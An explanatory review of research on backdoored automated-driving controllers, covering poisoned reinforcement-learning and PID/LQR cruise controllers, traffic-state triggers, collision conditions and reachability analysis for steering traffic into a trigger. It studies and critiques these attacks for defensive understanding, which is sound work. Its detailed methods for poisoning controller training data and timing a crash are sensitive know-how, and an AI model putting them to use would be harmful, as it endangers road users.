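# Backdoored driving controllers that crash into the vehicle ahead

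## Car following, learned controllers and backdoors

A driving controller turns an automated vehicle's measurements and plans into throttle, brake and steering commands. Someone with access to the data used to train it can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a chosen condition called the trigger. The controller drives normally until the trigger appears, and then it may accelerate towards the vehicle in front or fail to brake for it. The evidence for this comes from simulators and small laboratory robots, not from cars on public roads.

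In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues describe one such crash in the driving simulator CARLA. Three cars follow one another at 72 km/h, and the last has a backdoored cruise controller set to keep a distance of 15 metres. The attacker, driving the front car, slows down, speeds up and, eleven seconds in, slows down again. The middle car slows too, but the last car speeds up to 100 km/h. About a second later it starts to slow, too late to avoid hitting the middle car, and is going 19 km/h faster when they collide. The attacker drives on undamaged. With clean controllers, manoeuvres of this kind caused no crash in any of the researchers' simulations.

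### The layers of a driving system

Driving software usually has three layers, and a fault in any of them could produce that scene. Perception turns the raw output of cameras, radar, lidar (ranging by laser) and satellite positioning into a description of the car's motion and surroundings, including which objects are vehicles or pedestrians and where the lane boundaries run. Prediction and planning uses this description to estimate where other road users are likely to go and to produce a plan, which can be as detailed as a sequence of target positions and speeds. Control turns those targets into pedal and steering commands.

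The controller, the bottom layer of the driving system, receives very little information. In the cruise-control designs that Burbano and colleagues studied, the simpler controller receives only the distance to the vehicle ahead. The more elaborate one also receives the relative speed, the car's own acceleration and a running total of past distance errors. Neither receives images of the road or of the other car's brake lights. Even when perception locates a slowing car correctly and planning sets the right following distance, the car will still hit it if the controller responds to those correct inputs by accelerating.

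Planning and control sometimes overlap. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, studied a single neural network that receives the positions and speeds of vehicles and outputs an acceleration or a lane change, so it does some of the work of both layers. It can still be called a controller because its output is a command to the vehicle.

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* defines adaptive cruise control (ACC) as a speed control that follows a lead vehicle at a pre-selected gap, using the engine, power train and brakes. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes by itself. In ordinary cars, ACC works continuously while it is on, whereas AEB should brake on very few trips.

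### Gap, closing speed and time to collision

The gap is the distance from the front bumper of the following vehicle to the rear bumper of the lead vehicle, the one directly ahead in the same lane. (Definitions vary. Wang and colleagues measure from front bumper to front bumper, so in their notation two cars touch when the distance equals the length of the lead vehicle.) Closing speed is the follower's speed minus the leader's. Dividing the gap by the closing speed gives the time to collision:

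$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{v_{\text{follower}} - v_{\text{lead}}}$$

The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/00* (2021), which reproduces a United Nations regulation on emergency braking, adds that the value holds "at any instant in time".

Suppose two cars travel at 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, with a gap of 15 metres. The closing speed is zero, so the time to collision has no finite value. The lead car then brakes at 3 m/s². If the follower brakes equally hard at the same moment, the gap stays at 15 metres. If the follower holds its speed, after one second the gap is 13.5 metres, the closing speed is 3 m/s and the time to collision is 4.5 seconds. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², after one second the gap is 12.5 metres, the closing speed is 5 m/s and the time to collision is 2.5 seconds.

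The 2.5-second estimate is too long because the formula assumes a constant closing speed. Here the closing speed is still increasing, so the cars collide less than 1.5 seconds later. A person supervising the automation would have about 2.4 seconds, from the lead car's first braking to the impact, to notice the wrong response and override it. For comparison, the US tests of emergency braking against a stopped or slower lead vehicle start at a time to collision of 5 seconds, which is a gap of 83 metres when the test car is travelling at 80 km/h and the lead vehicle at 20 km/h.

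### Where a controller's behaviour comes from

A programmer can write a car-following rule by hand, but many controllers learn theirs from data or from practice in a simulator. This training gives an attacker a chance to insert a backdoor.

In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. At each step it receives the state of the traffic, picks an action, and gets back a reward and a new state. In the system of Wang and colleagues the state consists of vehicle positions and speeds, and the actions are accelerations and lane changes. A traffic simulator works out what happens next. The reward measures how well the traffic avoids stop-and-go waves, the jams that can form on a busy road without any accident to cause them. Training looks for a policy, meaning a rule from states to actions, that makes the expected long-run total as large as possible:

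$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

One neural network, the actor, chooses the acceleration, and a second, the critic, estimates the total reward that will follow from choosing it in that state. After each round, the training algorithm adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic rates more highly, and corrects the critic using the rewards actually received. No one programs in the rule "brake when the car ahead brakes". If the finished controller does brake, it is because braking increased the reward in training, and that behaviour is stored in a large set of network weights that no engineer can read as a rule. Anyone who can alter the rewards or the recorded examples can therefore alter the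 behaviour.

Classical controllers are much simpler. A proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller works from the error e, the measured value minus the wanted one:

$$u_k = K_p e_k + K_i \sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i T_s + K_d \frac{e_k - e_{k-1}}{T_s}$$

Here u is the command at step k and T is the time between steps. The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. If the target gap is 15 metres, the measured gap is 13.5 metres and the first gain is 0.4 (an invented value), the first term contributes braking of 0.6 m/s². A linear–quadratic regulator (LQR) also multiplies errors by fixed gains, but it uses several measurements at once and chooses the gains to minimise a weighted sum of the squared errors and squared control effort.

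According to Burbano and colleagues, designers often record a series of commands together with the vehicle's responses, then use an optimisation procedure to compute the gains from that record. This means that even a controller with three adjustable numbers can be affected by data poisoning, which is altering part of the training or tuning data so that the resulting system contains a flaw the attacker wants. Such a controller is a harder target in one respect, because a tampered value is easier to notice among so few parameters than among the weights of a neural network.

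### What makes a flaw a backdoor

Wang and colleagues define a backdoor by two conditions. Let M be the clean controller, M′ the backdoored one, T the set of trigger inputs, and y(x) the output that the attacker wants for a trigger input x. Away from the trigger, the two controllers must agree:

$$P_{x \notin T}\big(\lVert M'(x) - M(x) \rVert > \varepsilon_1\big) < \delta_1$$

On the trigger, the backdoored controller must do what the attacker chose:

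$$P_{x \in T}\big(\lVert M'(x) - y(x) \rVert > \varepsilon_2\big) < \delta_2$$

The ε values are tolerances and the δ values are small probabilities. In car following, the outputs are accelerations. If the first line had a tolerance of 0.1 m/s² and a probability of 0.01, the two controllers' commands would differ by more than 0.1 m/s² in fewer than 1% of ordinary situations.

The first condition compares the backdoored controller with the clean one, not with good driving, so a backdoored controller keeps any faults the clean one had. The condition also makes routine testing weak evidence against a backdoor, because a buyer who tries the controller in ordinary traffic is checking the condition the attacker designed it to meet. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) makes the same point about image classifiers, where good accuracy on the user's validation set cannot rule out a backdoor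 because the set holds only clean images.

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) state the first condition differently in *TrojDRL*, requiring the backdoored policy to earn about the same expected reward as the clean one when no trigger is present. This condition is looser because two controllers can earn nearly the same total reward and still act differently in some rare situation.

They also add a requirement that the two conditions leave out: the clean policy must perform about equally well with or without the trigger. This is important for car following because a trigger made of traffic movements, such as a car that brakes hard at short range, might make any controller crash. A crash would then not show that the controller had been tampered with. Burbano and colleagues can attribute the crashes to the backdoor because they recorded none with clean controllers.

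### Adversarial examples, remote hacking and accidental defects

Other failures can cause the same crash, including adversarial examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines these as modified inputs that make a model misbehave once it is in use. Gu and colleagues call them "bugs in non-malicious models". An attacker who relies on them has to search for an input that the finished model gets wrong, and the result may be an odd-looking pattern. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the trigger first and has the model made to respond to it, so the trigger can be as ordinary as a yellow sticky note. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated, because neural networks are meant to recognise features and treat them specially.

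Remote hacking means breaking into a vehicle's computers, typically over a network connection, and then sending commands or replacing software. Planting a backdoor may also involve a break-in. Burbano and colleagues, for example, consider an attacker who breaks into the data loggers of a manufacturer's test fleet. But that break-in happens before the engineers tune the controller, perhaps long before anybody buys the car. To cause the crash, the attacker needs no connection to the victim's car and only has to change something in its physical surroundings, for instance by driving in a certain way nearby. There is therefore nothing for a firewall in the car to block, and an investigator will find no foreign message in the car's logs.

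Accidental defects are the hardest to distinguish from backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues define attacks separately from ordinary design and implementation flaws, which makes sense because nobody chose the condition that triggers a defect or its outcome. But this difference in origin may leave no trace in the controller. They also cite a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. The pattern of crashes in a real fleet might still reveal a backdoor, since an attacker decides when and where the trigger appears.

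### History

Backdoors in neural networks go back to *BadNets* in 2017. Gu and colleagues trained a classifier of US traffic signs to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it carried a particular sticker, and tested it on images without using it to control a vehicle. Across the three stickers they tried, the backdoor worked on 90% to 94% of the test images. Average accuracy on clean images was between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for a network without the backdoor. They also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

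*TrojDRL* brought the idea to reinforcement learning in 2019. Kiourti and colleagues tested it on six Atari games, with a small patch in the corner of the screen as the trigger. The poisoned players did about as well as clean ones until the patch appeared, and then played badly. Altering 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough for attacks meant to make the player take one particular action. The paper mentions a self-driving car that steers at random, but only as an illustration.

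Wang and colleagues applied the method to a driving controller the following year. They replaced the patch with a combination of vehicle speeds and positions that another driver can create on the road. One of their two attacks, which they named the insurance attack, made the automated car run into the attacker's car so that the attacker could claim damages.

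## The first demonstration: a controller that accelerates when it should brake

Wang, Sarkar and colleagues first described the insurance attack in *Watch your back* (March 2020). They expanded the study into *Stop-and-Go*, which a security journal published the following year. Both versions of the experiment used a traffic simulator.

### A car that clears traffic jams

The backdoored controller drove one automated car in a ring of human-driven ones and was meant to keep the whole ring moving smoothly. The setup goes back to an experiment by Sugiyama and colleagues, who, according to Wang and colleagues, asked drivers to circle a track at the same constant speed with equal spacing. Small deviations soon grew into large ones, and stop-and-go waves travelled round the ring. Stern and colleagues later showed on a real track that one automated car following a simple hand-written rule could remove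 the waves.

In *Flow*, Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to do the same in simulation. Flow is a software framework that connects reinforcement learning to SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator that models each vehicle individually. In their ring, 21 of the 22 cars followed the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how people follow the car ahead. Under this model, a driver accelerates towards a preferred speed but holds back as the gap to the car ahead shrinks. The automated car received only its own speed, its speed relative to the car ahead, and the distance to that car.

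Wang and colleagues kept most of this arrangement. Their main test used a single-lane ring 230 metres long with 21 vehicles, one of them automated. At each step the training reward was:

$$r = \frac{1}{v_{\text{des}}}\left[v_{\text{des}} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (v_{\text{des}} - v_i)^2}\right]^+ + \frac{1}{\overline{\delta v}}\left[\overline{\delta v} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\Delta v_i)^2}\right]^+$$

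Here n is the number of vehicles, vᵢ is the speed of vehicle i, and Δv is the change in its speed since the last step. The other two symbols are the desired speed and the largest speed change possible in one step. If the expression in a bracket is negative, it counts as zero. The first term rewards speeds close to the desired one, and the second rewards steady driving. If every car drives steadily at half the desired speed, the reward for that step is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, out of a possible 2.

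Neither term contains the gap, so a crash costs reward only through the traffic it holds up.

Wang and colleagues let the jam develop for 100 seconds before switching on the clean controller, which cleared the waves in about 50 seconds. The cars then travelled at roughly 3.8 m/s (14 km/h), about 5 metres apart.

Wang and colleagues used a far larger network than the task required. It had two hidden layers of 256 neurons each and, with three or four inputs, about 67,000 adjustable numbers. Wu and colleagues got close to the best achievable traffic flow with two hidden layers of three neurons each, or about 30 adjustable numbers. The larger network's spare capacity leaves plenty of room for an extra rule covering a few unusual situations. Wang and colleagues did not report trying to put a backdoor in the smaller network, so it is unclear whether one would fit.

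### An ordinary traffic situation as the trigger

The trigger in *Stop-and-Go* is a combination of the automated car's speed, the lead vehicle's speed and the gap between them. For the insurance attack, these centre on 4.02 m/s, 1.99 m/s and 2.36 metres. A clean controller would brake at these values, but the backdoored one should accelerate at about 0.66 m/s².

The first version of the study used a single combination of three values as its trigger. No driver can reproduce three exact numbers in moving traffic, and even in the simulator the researchers could only get close to them. *Stop-and-Go* therefore defines the trigger as a region of traffic states, based on how drivers ordinarily behave. In this region, the lead vehicle is going faster than most drivers would with so little road in front of them, which gives it a natural reason to slow down. The automated car is close enough behind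 that it has to react. The lead vehicle then slows more sharply than usual. Because drivers differ, the definition requires each condition to hold with a probability of around 95% rather than setting one fixed threshold for everybody.

Wang and colleagues checked that the trigger did not stand out by measuring its Mahalanobis distance from the genuine training data. This measure scales each deviation by how much the genuine data vary in that direction. In the single-lane data, 99% of genuine samples lay within a distance of 26.98, and the centre of the insurance trigger lay at 8.8. Two standard detection methods also failed to find the trigger.

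The attacker drives the lead vehicle because from there they can influence all three measurements. They set one of the speeds directly, and slowing down also shrinks the gap and raises the closing speed. The attack leaves no sticker for an investigator to find, and a car slowing in dense traffic looks normal. The lead position also suits the motive, since in many countries the driver behind is at fault in a rear-end collision. (The research arm of the reinsurance company Swiss Re was among the study's funders.) However, the attacker has to sit in the car that gets hit, a drawback that the later attack by Burbano and colleagues avoids.

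Wang and colleagues planted the backdoor by retraining the finished controller on 80,000 genuine examples and 800 tampered ones. They also argued mathematically that as roads gain lanes and junctions, a controller without a backdoor needs more training data, but the number of samples needed to describe the trigger region stays the same. That number depends only on how widely drivers' reaction times, distances and braking rates vary, and on the accuracy the attacker wants.

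The argument is weaker than it sounds. For a quantity that varies over a range of one unit, the formula requires about 1.8 billion samples to estimate the distribution to within a tenth of a unit. The attack worked with 800, so the formula is a poor guide to how many samples an attacker needs. It also covers only the description of the trigger region. Only an experiment can show whether a bigger controller, trained on richer traffic, would learn the hidden behaviour as readily.

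### The condition for a collision

The attacker also has to choose how hard the car should accelerate. Wang and colleagues look for an acceleration a that satisfies:

$$v_{\text{follower}}\,\tau + a\tau^2 - \left(\text{gap} + v_{\text{lead}}\,\tau\right) > \varepsilon$$

The first two terms are the distance the automated car covers in a short time τ. The bracket is the gap plus the farthest the lead vehicle could travel in that time without speeding up. If the first distance exceeds the second, the cars collide. The researchers set τ to one second and the margin ε to 5 centimetres.

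This condition uses aτ², whereas the standard formula for distance under constant acceleration has ½aτ², as did the first version of the study. The simulator may explain the difference. By default, SUMO calculates a vehicle's new speed and then moves the vehicle at that speed for the whole step, which gives aτ² when one step lasts τ. The choice makes little difference for the published crashes because the accelerations are small and the times short.

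Wang and colleagues add that once the condition holds, it continues to hold until the crash. The gap only shrinks from then on, so the controller keeps receiving inputs that trigger the harmful command. The attacker therefore only has to reach the trigger region once, rather than steer the other car through the whole collision. This assumes that the lead vehicle does not speed up again.

### Results on one lane and on two

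In the main run, the researchers took over the lead vehicle 308 seconds into the simulation and held it at about 2.2 m/s for one second. At that moment the automated car was travelling at 3.99 m/s, 2.17 metres behind the lead vehicle, which was travelling at 2.23 m/s. The backdoored controller accelerated at 0.78 m/s². By second 309 the car had hit the lead vehicle and both had stopped. The other vehicles in the ring stopped behind them. When the researchers repeated the run with the clean controller, the car braked at 2.98 m/s² and did not crash.

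They then launched the attack from 20 random starting arrangements of the traffic, and it succeeded every time. With 95% confidence, the true success rate is at least 86%. But all 20 runs used the same ring and the same number of cars, and the researchers describe the clean controller's behaviour for only one run in each set-up.

To compare the controllers without an attack, the researchers switched each one on at 100, 150 and 200 seconds and let it drive for 400 seconds each time. The backdoored controller earned an average total reward of 468.198 and the clean one 469.210, a difference of about 0.2%. This supports the claim that the backdoor stays hidden in normal driving, but only in the looser sense that Kiourti and colleagues use, because the researchers compared total rewards and not individual commands.

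A trigger made of ordinary traffic could also occur by chance, and a controller that crashes at random would soon attract attention. The rewards suggest that this did not happen in the test, since a crash would have stopped the ring and greatly reduced the total. But if the researchers ran each starting time once, the test covered only 20 minutes of simulated driving. The controller had also just smoothed the traffic, so the cars kept similar speeds and larger gaps. No one knows how often human drivers would produce the trigger by accident over months on real roads.

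The same method can also make the controller brake when it should accelerate. In what Wang and colleagues call a congestion attack, the lead vehicle slowed to 3.64 m/s while the automated car was more than 13 metres behind it at 3.99 m/s. The clean controller would have accelerated slightly, but the backdoored one braked at 2.1 m/s² and accelerated again five seconds later. This restarted the jam the controller was supposed to prevent, and some cars on the ring came to a complete stop.

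The researchers also tested whether the backdoor was a side effect of overfitting, which happens when a large network memorises details of its training data. They retrained with a penalty on large weights, a common remedy. The clean controller still cleared jams, and the backdoored one still crashed one second after the trigger appeared. The only penalty they tried was weak, so a stronger one might have made a difference.

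The second road was a two-lane ring of the same length, with 21 vehicles in each lane. The clean controller relieved congestion by changing lanes rapidly, which it had learned to do in training. It received data on the vehicles ahead and behind in both lanes, but the trigger involved only the vehicle directly in front. At the moment of the attack, the automated car was travelling at 3.80 m/s and the lead vehicle, 2.08 metres ahead, at 1.81 m/s. The backdoored controller accelerated at just 0.09 m/s², and the car crashed within about a second. The clean controller braked at 0.98 m/s² and avoided the collision.

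In the two-lane test, the attacker wanted an acceleration of 0.69 m/s². The backdoor commanded only a fraction of that, but the car still crashed. The actual speeds and gap were some way from the centre of the trigger region, and a network trained on a limited set of examples tends to interpolate between them.

### The published crash, worked by hand

The speeds and gaps that Wang and colleagues published are enough to separate two causes of the single-lane crash: the acceleration that the backdoor added and the braking that it removed. If the lead vehicle keeps a constant speed, as it did during the attack, the gap after t seconds is:

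$$\text{gap}(t) = d - wt - \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

Here d is the gap at the trigger, w is the closing speed and a is the follower's acceleration. The closing speed is 3.99 − 2.23 = 1.76 m/s. With an acceleration of 0.78 m/s², the gap of 2.17 metres reaches zero after 1.01 seconds. If the follower had held its speed, it would have hit the lead vehicle after 2.17 / 1.76 = 1.23 seconds.

So the cars collide in either case. The acceleration brings the impact forward by about 0.2 seconds and raises the closing speed at contact from 1.76 to 2.55 m/s, which is about 9 km/h, the pace of a jog. That is a harder knock. But whether there is a collision at all depends on the braking. To avoid contact, the follower has to lose its closing speed before it has used up the gap, which takes a steady deceleration of at least:

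$$b = \frac{w^2}{2d}$$

For this crash b is 0.71 m/s², which is light braking. The clean controller braked about four times as hard, and at that rate it would have matched the lead vehicle's speed after closing only half a metre of the gap. Most of the harm in this crash therefore came from the backdoored controller's failure to brake.

The table shows the same calculations for the other runs that Wang and colleagues describe. Speeds are in m/s, distances in metres and accelerations in m/s², with negative values for braking.

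| Run | Closing speed | Gap | Time to contact with no acceleration | Braking needed to avoid contact | Backdoored command | Clean command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lane | 1.76 | 2.17 | 1.23 s | 0.71 | +0.78 | −2.98 |
| Two lanes | 1.99 | 2.08 | 1.05 s | 0.95 | +0.09 | −0.98 |
| First version of the study | 3.63 | 3.44 | 0.95 s | 1.91 | −0.11 | −1.64 |
| One lane, with penalty on large weights | 1.18 | 2.78 | 2.35 s | 0.25 | not given | not given |

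The two-lane crash is the clearest case. Its acceleration brings contact forward from 1.05 to 1.02 seconds, a difference of no practical importance. In the first version of the study the car even slowed slightly, at 0.11 m/s², and still crashed. (A caption in that version gives a very different command, an acceleration of 3.859 m/s². This is probably a mistake, since the researchers capped every vehicle at 3 m/s².)

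The run with the weight penalty doesn't fit the pattern, because the acceleration must have contributed much to the crash. Without acceleration, the cars would have taken 2.35 seconds to touch, but the researchers report the crash one second after the trigger. A crash that early requires an acceleration of about 3.2 m/s² by ordinary physics, or 1.6 m/s² by the researchers' own collision condition.

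The table also shows that the clean controller had little margin in two of the runs. On two lanes it needed to brake at 0.95 m/s² and braked at 0.98, which would have left the cars 6 centimetres apart if it had held that rate. In the first version it braked below the steady rate needed, so it must have avoided a crash by braking harder a moment later or because the lead vehicle sped up again. A slightly worse clean controller might have crashed in the traffic conditions the attacker's car created. These runs still meet Kiourti and colleagues' requirement that a clean policy should cope with the trigger, but by a small margin.

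Acceleration makes more difference when the gap is longer. In the earlier example of two cars at 72 km/h with a gap of 15 metres, a follower that holds its speed hits the braking lead vehicle after 3.2 seconds, while one that accelerates hits it after 2.4 seconds. The acceleration removes 0.8 seconds in which a driver or a separate braking system could step in. It shortens the time to intervene even in the slow single-lane crash, where a backup system that brakes at 2.98 m/s² would have to start within 0.65 seconds of the trigger, compared with 0.94 seconds if the car had only held its speed.

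### The safety check inside the simulator

SUMO has a safeguard against such crashes. According to the SUMO manual page *Change Vehicle State*, a vehicle under outside control may by default drive only at speeds that the car-following model calculates to be safe. Another page, *Safety*, explains that a user who wants to cause collisions by overriding safe speeds has to disable this check. Wang and colleagues do not report how they set it, but it was presumably off, since their car drove into the one ahead on command. Flow's fail-safes are also an optional module.

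Switching the check off is reasonable in an experiment on what a controller will do when nothing stops it, but it means that the 20 crashes in 20 attempts measure the controller alone. The simulated car had no independent emergency brake, and the experiment doesn't show how many of the crashes one would have prevented.

By default, the simulator records a collision as soon as the gap falls below a minimum of 2.5 metres, before the vehicles touch, because its standard driver model should never come closer than that. Users can lower the threshold so that only physical contact counts. The researchers must have set it below the default, because the single-lane attack began at a gap of 2.17 metres and they recorded the crash a second later. The hand calculation gives contact after 1.01 seconds, which is consistent with a threshold at or near zero.

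The cars travelled at about 14 km/h on a simple closed loop, with no junctions, pedestrians, hills or bends that a driver would have to slow for. The controller only had to follow traffic smoothly and, in the second test, change lanes. It got speeds and distances directly from the simulator, whereas a real car has to estimate them from radar or cameras. Errors in those estimates might make a trigger region less than a metre across hard to hit deliberately, or easy to hit by accident.

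### From which traffic states can the attacker reach the trigger?

In these experiments, the researchers found a suitable moment by trial and error and then set the lead vehicle's speed directly. A driver on a road would have to bring the traffic into the trigger region from whatever state it was in. In *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues from the same research group asked which starting states make this possible.

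They describe the traffic by the same three numbers, the two speeds and the gap. The target is the set of states that lead to a crash if the backdoored car accelerates at 0.5 m/s² for one second, which by the collision condition means:

$$\text{gap} + v_{\text{lead}} - v_{\text{follower}} - 0.5 \le 0$$

With speeds in metres per second and the gap in metres, the single-lane crash reported by Wang and colleagues gives 2.17 + 2.23 − 3.99 − 0.5 = −0.09, which is just inside the target. The two-lane crash gives −0.41, which is also inside. The crash with the weight penalty gives +1.10, which is outside and is another sign that this crash needed a much stronger acceleration.

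The backward reachable set then contains every state from which some behaviour of the lead vehicle leads into the target in a given time:

$$\mathcal{R}(t) = \{\,x : \text{there is a control } u \text{ with } \zeta(0; x, t, u) \in \mathcal{G}_0\,\}$$

Here x is the starting state, u is the sequence of accelerations the attacker chooses for the lead vehicle, and G is the target. The symbol ζ is the state the traffic reaches at time zero if it starts from x at the earlier time t. The calculation is "backward" because it starts from the crash and finds the earlier states that could lead to it.

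Suppose both cars travel at 3.8 m/s with a gap of 5 metres, and the follower does not react at all. To reach the target in ten seconds, the lead vehicle has to brake at only 0.075 m/s². To reach it in one second, it has to brake at 3 m/s², the limit in the first version of the ring experiment. Reaching it in half a second would require 7.2 m/s², above that limit. So this state is in the ten-second set, on the edge of the one-second set and outside the half-second set. An attacker with more time can start from more states and drive less conspicuously.

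A real follower reacts, which makes the true calculation difficult because the reaction comes from a neural network, for which nobody has a simple equation. Li and colleagues therefore fitted a substitute model to data from the simulator. They replaced the three numbers with ten products of them, such as one speed squared times the gap, and looked for a linear rule that predicts how these ten quantities change. This technique, called a Koopman approximation, loses some accuracy but produces a model that splits into smaller parts. Splitting the model helps because direct methods for computing reachable sets become too slow beyond about five variables.

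They used the substitute model to compute, for each state, the lowest value of the target expression that the lead vehicle can produce in the time available. A state belongs to the set if that value is zero or less. The same calculation gives the attacker's best sequence of accelerations.

Errors in the substitute model could build up over the many small steps of a prediction. Li and colleagues prove that they stay below a fixed ceiling if the linear model is stable, meaning that it damps disturbances. The ceiling can be high. In their small numerical example, which has three variables and barely damps disturbances, it is a thousand times the error of a single step. The proof rules out runaway errors but does not show that the predicted sets are accurate, so evidence for their accuracy must come from simulation.

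For that test they drew 1,000 random starting states from the computed sets and applied the computed accelerations to the lead vehicle, while the actual learned controller drove the car behind. The traffic reached the target in more than 99% of cases. In one ten-second example the lead vehicle slowed at 0.07 m/s² and then held its speed. Even if it had slowed for the full ten seconds, it would have lost only 2.5 km/h, which a following driver or an investigator could hardly tell from ordinary driving. In another example the lead vehicle took half a second to reach the trigger, and the crash followed about a second later.

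The 99% applies only to starting states that the researchers took from the sets they had already computed to be dangerous, not to traffic situations in general. It shows that they computed those sets well, at least for this controller, but not how often a car in real traffic would be in one of them. Some of the starting states were probably unusual. In the half-second example, the trigger came at speeds of about 4 and 2 m/s with a gap of 2.2 metres. At those speeds the gap can have shrunk by no more than about a metre in the time available, so the cars must have been only about 3 metres apart when the attack began. That is closer than the 5 metres or so that the clean controller had kept in *Stop-and-Go*.

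In the study's simulator, an attacker didn't need luck or very precise driving to hit a trigger made of speeds and distances. Mild, well-timed slowing was enough once the cars were in the right region.

The sets could also help a defender. Li and colleagues suggest, as future work, training the controller to stay in states from which the trigger is unreachable, even if the lead vehicle behaves in the worst possible way. A defender would not need to know the attacker's trigger, because the target set in their study comes from the physics of a collision and an assumed acceleration. Anyone can compute a version of it for a car they suspect.

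The restriction has two problems. First, staying out of reach requires a longer gap, and the ring had little room for one. If the cars were 5 metres long, as in the simulations of Wu and colleagues, 21 of them left an average gap of 6 metres, and a more cautious car would have lost some of the smooth flow it was meant to provide. Second, if the controller learns the restriction in training, an attacker who can poison that training may be able to poison the restriction too. A limit enforced by separate software would not have this weakness. The group also worked on removing the backdoor itself, in a second paper from March 2023 by Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), *Optimal Smoothing Distribution Exploration for Backdoor Neutralization in Deep Learning-based Traffic Systems*.

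## Backdoors in ordinary cruise-control algorithms

*BADControl*, by Burbano and colleagues, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, showed that a controller with only a few adjustable numbers can hold a backdoor. An ordinary cruise controller may have three or four, compared with about 67,000 in the ring-road controller that Wang and colleagues tampered with. Burbano and colleagues planted the backdoor in PID and LQR controllers by altering the driving records used to compute the gains. It was triggered when the car ahead sped up and slowed down at a particular rhythm.

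### How PID and LQR controllers follow a car

A PID controller with only its first term would follow the car ahead like a weight on a spring. When the gap is too long, the car accelerates, and the longer the gap, the harder it accelerates. By the time the gap is right, the car is going faster than the one ahead, so it gets too close, brakes and overshoots in the other direction. With the gain of 0.4 from the earlier example, each full swing would take about ten seconds, and the controller would not damp the swings.

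The derivative term damps the swinging by responding to how fast the gap is changing, so the car eases off before it reaches the right distance. The integral term corrects errors that persist, such as a car falling slightly too far behind on a long climb. It adds up the error over time until the controller applies enough extra throttle to remove it. Too much integral action makes the car swing again, because the accumulated correction continues after the error has gone.

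With an LQR, the designer chooses only the weights in the total cost, and a calculation then finds the gains:

$$c = \sum_k \left( x_k^\top Q\, x_k + u_k^\top R\, u_k \right)$$

Here x lists the errors at step k, u is the commanded acceleration, and Q and R are tables of weights. A heavy weight on the gap error makes the car hold its distance strictly, while a heavy weight on acceleration makes the ride gentler. The cruise controller uses four measurements, so the result is four fixed gains.

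Both designs depend on how the car responds to throttle and brake, which engineers can work out from physics or from recorded drives. In the PID method that Burbano and colleagues attacked, the engineer specifies how the car should respond, and an optimisation procedure uses the recorded drives to find the gains that come closest to producing that response. The LQR method also computes gains directly from recorded drives. Neither method requires engineers to build a model of the car, but a false record produces the wrong gains. For example, if the record makes the brakes look stronger than they are, the gains will suit a car with stronger brakes.

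### A flaw that appears at one frequency

Burbano and colleagues based their backdoor on the controller's frequency response, because a poor frequency response does little harm in steady driving but is something another driver can exploit on purpose. If an attacker simply made the controller bad at keeping its distance, the engineers would notice in testing and discard it.

Suppose the lead vehicle's speed rises and falls smoothly at a steady rhythm. The follower's speed will rise and fall at the same rhythm, but with a delay and usually by a different amount. The gain at that frequency is the size of the follower's speed variation divided by the size of the leader's. A gain of 1 passes the variation on unchanged, and a higher gain enlarges it. Gain can depend on frequency, just as small pushes build up a large movement in a child's swing when they match its natural rhythm but have little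 effect at other rhythms.

The H-infinity norm is the largest gain at any frequency:

$$\lVert G \rVert_\infty = \sup_{\omega}\, \sigma_{\max}\big(G(e^{j\omega})\big)$$

G describes the car and controller together, and ω is the frequency. The symbol σ with the subscript "max" covers systems with several inputs and outputs, by taking the combination that grows the most. Engineers usually quote gains in decibels, where 0 dB means a factor of 1 and the conversion is:

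$$\text{gain} = 10^{\,\text{dB}/20}$$

Control engineers normally try to keep this norm low so that no disturbance can grow much, but the attacker wants it high. The attacker alters the record so that the tuning procedure chooses controller gains that produce a high peak at one frequency, while keeping the controller stable and the changes to the record small. For cruise control, the poisoned PID had a peak gain of 3.3 dB (a factor of about 1.5) and the poisoned LQR had a peak gain of 14.31 dB (about 5.2).

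The tampering can be modest. For a lane-keeping controller, Burbano and colleagues altered 10% of the recorded values, each by no more than a thousandth of the largest value in the record. This raised the peak gain from 1 to about 2.5.

A follower that amplifies the lead vehicle's surges uses up the gap between them. Suppose the surges carry the lead vehicle alternately 3 metres ahead of and 3 metres behind where it would have been at a steady speed. A follower with a gain of 1 and no delay makes the same surges, so the gap stays constant. With a gain of 1.5 the gap grows and shrinks by 1.5 metres, and with a gain of 5.2 by 12.6 metres. Delay makes this worse because the follower is still surging forward when the lead vehicle drops back. If the follower lags by a quarter of a cycle, the gap grows and shrinks by 5.4 metres with a gain of 1.5 and by 15.9 metres with a gain of 5.2, which is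 more than enough to close a 15-metre gap.

These figures are only illustrative. Burbano and colleagues compute the gain from an outside disturbance to the quantities the controller measures, which is not exactly the ratio between two cars' movements. The gain also describes a swing that has continued long enough to become steady, whereas their published crash came after little more than one cycle.

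### The simulated crashes

In CARLA, Burbano and colleagues put a third car with a clean cruise controller between the attacker and the victim. They tested speeds of 72, 88 and 104 km/h and following distances of 15 and 20 metres. When the attacker's acceleration and braking peaked at 3 m/s² or less, the backdoored PID crashed in 33% of runs and the backdoored LQR in 78%. At peaks between 3.5 and 5 m/s², both crashed every time. The clean controllers never crashed.

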